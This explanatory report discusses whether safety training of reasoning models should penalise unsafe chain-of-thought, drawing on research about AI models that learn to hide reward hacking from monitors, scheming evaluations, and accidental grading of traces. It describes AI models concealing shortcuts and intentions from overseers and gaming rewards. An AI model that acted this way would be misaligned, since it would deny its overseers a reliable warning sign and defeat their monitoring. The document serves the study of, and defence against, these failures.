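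*SAVeR²* tries to prevent the loss of ability directly. At each training step, it calculates one update that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning on ordinary tasks. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety update. Suppose a model has two weights, and the safety update would change them by (3, −1) and the reasoning update by (0, 2). The updates would move the second weight in opposite directions, so the method reduces the safety update to (3, 0). For small steps, this keeps safety training from undoing progress on the ordinary tasks in the training set, but it doesn't protect skills that those tasks don't use.

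## Should unsafe reasoning be penalised?

Most of these methods lower a model's reward for some of what it writes in its reasoning trace. A model can avoid that penalty by reasoning more safely, but it can also leave the unsafe part out of the trace and act on it anyway. Its overseers then lose a warning sign, and its behaviour is no safer. This is the main objection to rewards that score the reasoning.

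Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning trace, or "chain of thought", for signs of intended misbehaviour gives overseers an unusual opportunity to catch it, though some misbehaviour will go undetected. They think this opportunity may be fragile, and they recommend that developers consider how their training decisions affect it.

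### How a penalty can teach silence

Suppose a model has to solve a geometry problem from a photographed worksheet, and somebody has pencilled the answer in the margin. A correct answer earns 1 point. To discourage copying, the developer deducts 1 point if the trace mentions the pencilled answer. The model writes eight responses:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Four copy the answer and mention it | 0 | −0.77 each |
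| Two copy the answer without mentioning it | 1 | +1.29 each |
| One solves the problem | 1 | +1.29 |
| One tries to solve it and fails | 0 | −0.77 |

Without the penalty, all seven correct responses would have had an advantage of +0.38. With the penalty, the two silent copies and the one honest solution each get more than three times that advantage. Since there are more silent copies than honest solutions, training may well produce a model that copies without mentioning it.

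A model that copies an answer can gain by leaving the copying out of its reasoning, because the answer still earns full marks. Hiding unsafe behaviour helps much less if it also shows up in the answer and a grader catches it there. If a judge model detects 90% of unsafe answers, for example, an unsafe response whose reasoning looks safe earns the point only 10% of the time, far less often than a safe response that satisfies the judge 80% of the time. Concealment is therefore most likely when the answer doesn't reveal the fault, such as a misread warning label that doesn't affect the result, or when the judge can't recognise the answer as unsafe.

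### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. They give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not lead to a production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that were silent, meaning that the model didn't mention them, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

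The 61% therefore measures terminology, not shortcuts. If hacks rose by 26%, as the solution features suggest, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80, so much of the drop in terminology must have another cause. The model may have mentioned its hacks more briefly, or written less about hacks it considered but didn't use. Anyone tracking only the terminology would have concluded that the model was behaving much better when it was probably behaving worse.

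Google also did a comparable run after removing the grader's access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first one. However, this compares only two runs, and it concerns shortcuts rather than dangerous images. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported in March 2025 that penalizing a model's stated intentions could lead it to hide them.

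Models may also differ in how easily they learn to hide things. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled the content of its traces better than any current model on a benchmark created after its release. Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presents a lack of control as reassuring. Results from one developer's models may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

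### The case for a penalty

A trace that users can read is part of the output. A model could write out a dangerous procedure while considering a request, decide that it shouldn't help, and then refuse politely. A grader that reads only the answer would give the refusal full marks, but the user would still have the procedure. A company that runs its own model can hide the trace or show a summary instead. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone who runs the model can read the full trace, so the company has to prevent harmful traces through training. DeepSeek-R1 was released with open weights and a readable trace, and its safety reward covered the trace.

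Unsafe answers tend to follow unsafe reasoning, at least on many jailbreaks. Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer has made some models safer than scoring the answer alone. If unsafe reasoning helps cause unsafe answers, a developer who refuses to train against it gives up a useful way to make models safer.

Whether to penalise unsafe reasoning also depends on how useful the reasoning trace is as a warning sign. Training against a trace loses little if the trace reveals little. Traces can be incomplete (Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025), and the problem may be worse with pictures, since Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models mention misleading cues in an image less often than cues in text. A monitor that reads only text also can't tell that "the bottle contains water" is a mistake without seeing the photo. Nobody has measured how much the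 traces of image models reveal about the errors that matter for safety.

These arguments are strongest for small open models that people run themselves, whose traces may go unmonitored. They are weaker for a company's own agents, because the company can read their traces and keep them private.

### Four ways to treat a trace

Developers have more choices than penalizing unsafe reasoning or ignoring it, and the concealment objection doesn't apply equally to all of them.

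A grader can penalise forbidden thoughts by lowering the reward whenever the trace contains a harmful plan or a stated intention to misbehave. This approach is the most vulnerable to the objection, because the only evidence of the harmful plan or intention is the model's own account, which the model can remove by writing less.

Such a penalty can also discourage good reasoning. A model that recognizes a hazard often has to name it. In the photo of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner, the model reasons most safely when it works out that the mixture gives off chlorine gas. A crude grader could mark this reasoning down for describing how to make a poisonous gas, and score a trace higher if the model refuses without identifying the danger.

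Training can reward visual grounding and consistency. A judge model that can see the image can check whether a label says what the trace claims and whether the answer follows from the trace. The image is evidence that the model being trained didn't write, so omitting a confession from the trace doesn't help it pass. That model could still avoid errors by making fewer claims about the image. Yi and colleagues' grading rules partly guard against this by deducting points for vague or missing references to the image.

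Consistency is easier to fake than grounding because the model writes both the trace and the answer. A model could choose an answer because of the word "water" on a strip of tape, then justify it by describing the liquid as clear and colourless. The description might be accurate and the answer might follow from it, yet the trace would hide the real reason. Rewards of this kind are probably less likely to encourage concealment than a penalty on forbidden thoughts, but they don't eliminate the risk. SaFeR-VLM's reasoning score combines the two.

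OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the best-known method of teaching safe reasoning by example, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave a reasoning model safety-related requests along with the relevant policies, so that the model's traces referred to those policies. A reward model, which was also given the policies, filtered the resulting examples. OpenAI removed the policy text from the prompts and used supervised fine-tuning on the remaining examples, which taught the model to recall the policies and reason about them unprompted.

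In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends o1 an encoded request for help with payments that the police can't track. In its reasoning trace, the model decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, goes through the policy and refuses. The trace has to spell out the harmful request to do this, so a penalty on harmful text would have discouraged some of the reasoning that led to the refusal.

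The same reward model then scored responses during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement describes the whole method as a mix of process-based and outcome-based supervision, but doesn't specify whether the reward model could read the trace at this stage. According to an explainer by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, the reward model received only the prompt and the final response because of the concealment objection. On this account, OpenAI judged traces when choosing examples for the model to imitate, but stopped once the model could earn more reward by changing them.

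In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may have behaved better partly because they got better at recognizing tests. It also says that its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

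Smaller projects have adapted the method. *STAR-1* (2025) wrote policies for eight categories of harm, each with an objective and rules for responding, and used them to generate about a thousand training examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used stronger reasoning models to teach weaker ones. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts. The paper attributes the unsafe behaviour that remained after training to the base model.

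Training a model to imitate example reasoning traces doesn't reward it for hiding anything, but it can teach the model what a respectable trace looks like. A commenter on a review by the safety organization Redwood Research suggests that fine-tuning on traces might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice. If a text-only model wrote the examples, as in one of the remedies described earlier, they can also teach a model to write as if it had looked at an image when it hasn't.

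A developer can keep the reasoning trace away from every grader used in training, so that only the answer is judged, and use a separate monitor to check the trace for signs of unsafe reasoning. The monitor can also intervene while the model is in use, as in the defence by Ghosal and colleagues.

Keeping graders away from the trace doesn't fully protect it, however. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes two ways that training on the answer can also change the trace. First, the same weights produce both, so a model that learns to leave something out of its answers may leave it out of its traces too. Second, the answer depends on the trace before it, so if safe-looking traces tend to lead to safe-looking answers, rewarding those answers also reinforces those traces. The note's experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solving text puzzles. One proposed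 remedy is to use separate models for the reasoning and the answer.

Spillover makes some of the earlier evidence harder to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded a text-only model for safe answers, more of its traces recognized the harm in a request. The model may have reasoned better, or its traces may have come to resemble the rewarded answers. Probably both happened, and counting safe-looking traces can't distinguish the two effects.

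The KL penalty, which holds a model close to its earlier self, may be another source of misleading traces. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them. The models learned to do so anyway, but only the one trained with a KL penalty produced a trace that didn't match its behaviour. The penalty may have kept the model's wording obedient while the reward changed what it did. This evidence is preliminary, with only one run with the penalty and one without. If the result holds up, it would be awkward, because the same penalty may also help to preserve a model's caution.

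### What developers did in 2026

Google's stated policy is not to penalise the reasoning. OpenAI lists trace monitoring as one of several defences, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review. By contrast, the judge for StepFun's image model penalised correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning.

Keeping traces away from graders has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) discusses OpenAI's discovery that graders had read the traces during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. OpenAI found this after building an automated detection system. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. Anthropic made a similar mistake and exposed traces in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

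OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Access to the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a general measure of how well the models could be monitored stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is rare events. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up about 15 in every million responses (the review's figure is ten times too high because of a multiplication error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the subject, and the general measure would hardly change. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this sort at perhaps 3%.

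OpenAI's reassuring results don't carry over to the image-safety methods, because the traces barely influenced its graders. A judge like SaFeR-VLM's is instructed to score the trace, and that score makes up nearly half of the reward. The reviewer suggests a rough rule for comparing the two, but notes that research hasn't firmly established it. The rule estimates the pressure on traces by multiplying the number of responses by the share of the variation in reward that comes from the trace. By this rule, 50,000 responses scored entirely on their traces would exert as much pressure as 500 million in which the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation. One pass through SaFeR-VLM's 10,000 questions, with five responses to each, produces 50,000 responses. Even a small academic project could therefore put more pressure on its traces than accidental trace grading would in a much larger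 run.

The harm from a damaged trace also depends on who relied on it. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't depend much on monitoring traces. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

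### Testing image models for concealment

The published evaluations of SaFeR-VLM, SafeGRPO, SRPO, SAFE-PRO and CoSMo-RL measure how safe the responses are, but not whether a trace still reveals unsafe reasoning when it occurs. A fall in the number of unsafe traces could mean that a model reasons more safely or that it conceals unsafe reasoning better. The improvement in final behaviour is more encouraging, because a model couldn't achieve it just by making its traces look safer. SAFE-PRO, for example, reduced the share of conversations that ended unsafely. But some unsafe answers remained, and their traces may have become less informative.

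A test would need to establish why a model gave an answer without relying on its trace, and edited images could make this possible. Researchers could collect photos of bottles with a corrosive-hazard symbol and make two versions of each, one with "water" handwritten on a strip of tape and one with blank tape. If a model reliably recommends drinking the liquid only when the word is there, then the word caused the unsafe answer. The researchers could then count how many of the traces for those unsafe answers give the word as a reason.

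Researchers could test whether penalising unsafe reasoning helps by training several copies of one model on the same safety questions. The first copy would be rewarded for safe answers by a judge that can't read its reasoning trace. The second would get the same reward plus a penalty for unsafe reasoning. Others could be rewarded for grounding and consistency, or learn from examples of safe reasoning first. Every copy would need testing before and after training, because rewarding answers alone could also change the reasoning. Each version would also need several runs with different random seeds, and the final evaluation should use a different judge from the one used in training.

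Suppose the first two copies gave these results on 1,000 photos:

| Training | Unsafe answers | Trace reveals the cause | Trace conceals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for safe answers | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| With a penalty for unsafe reasoning | 40 | 10 | 30 |

If nobody reads the traces, the penalty makes the model safer, reducing unsafe answers from 50 to 40. But if a monitor catches 90% of the cases in which the trace reveals the cause, 14 unsafe answers get past it without the penalty and 31 with it. In general, if the monitor catches a share m of those cases, 50 − 40m unsafe answers get through without the penalty and 40 − 10m with it. The two are equal when m is one third. With these invented figures, a developer who expects nobody to monitor the model should use the penalty, and one whose monitor catches more than a third of those cases should not.
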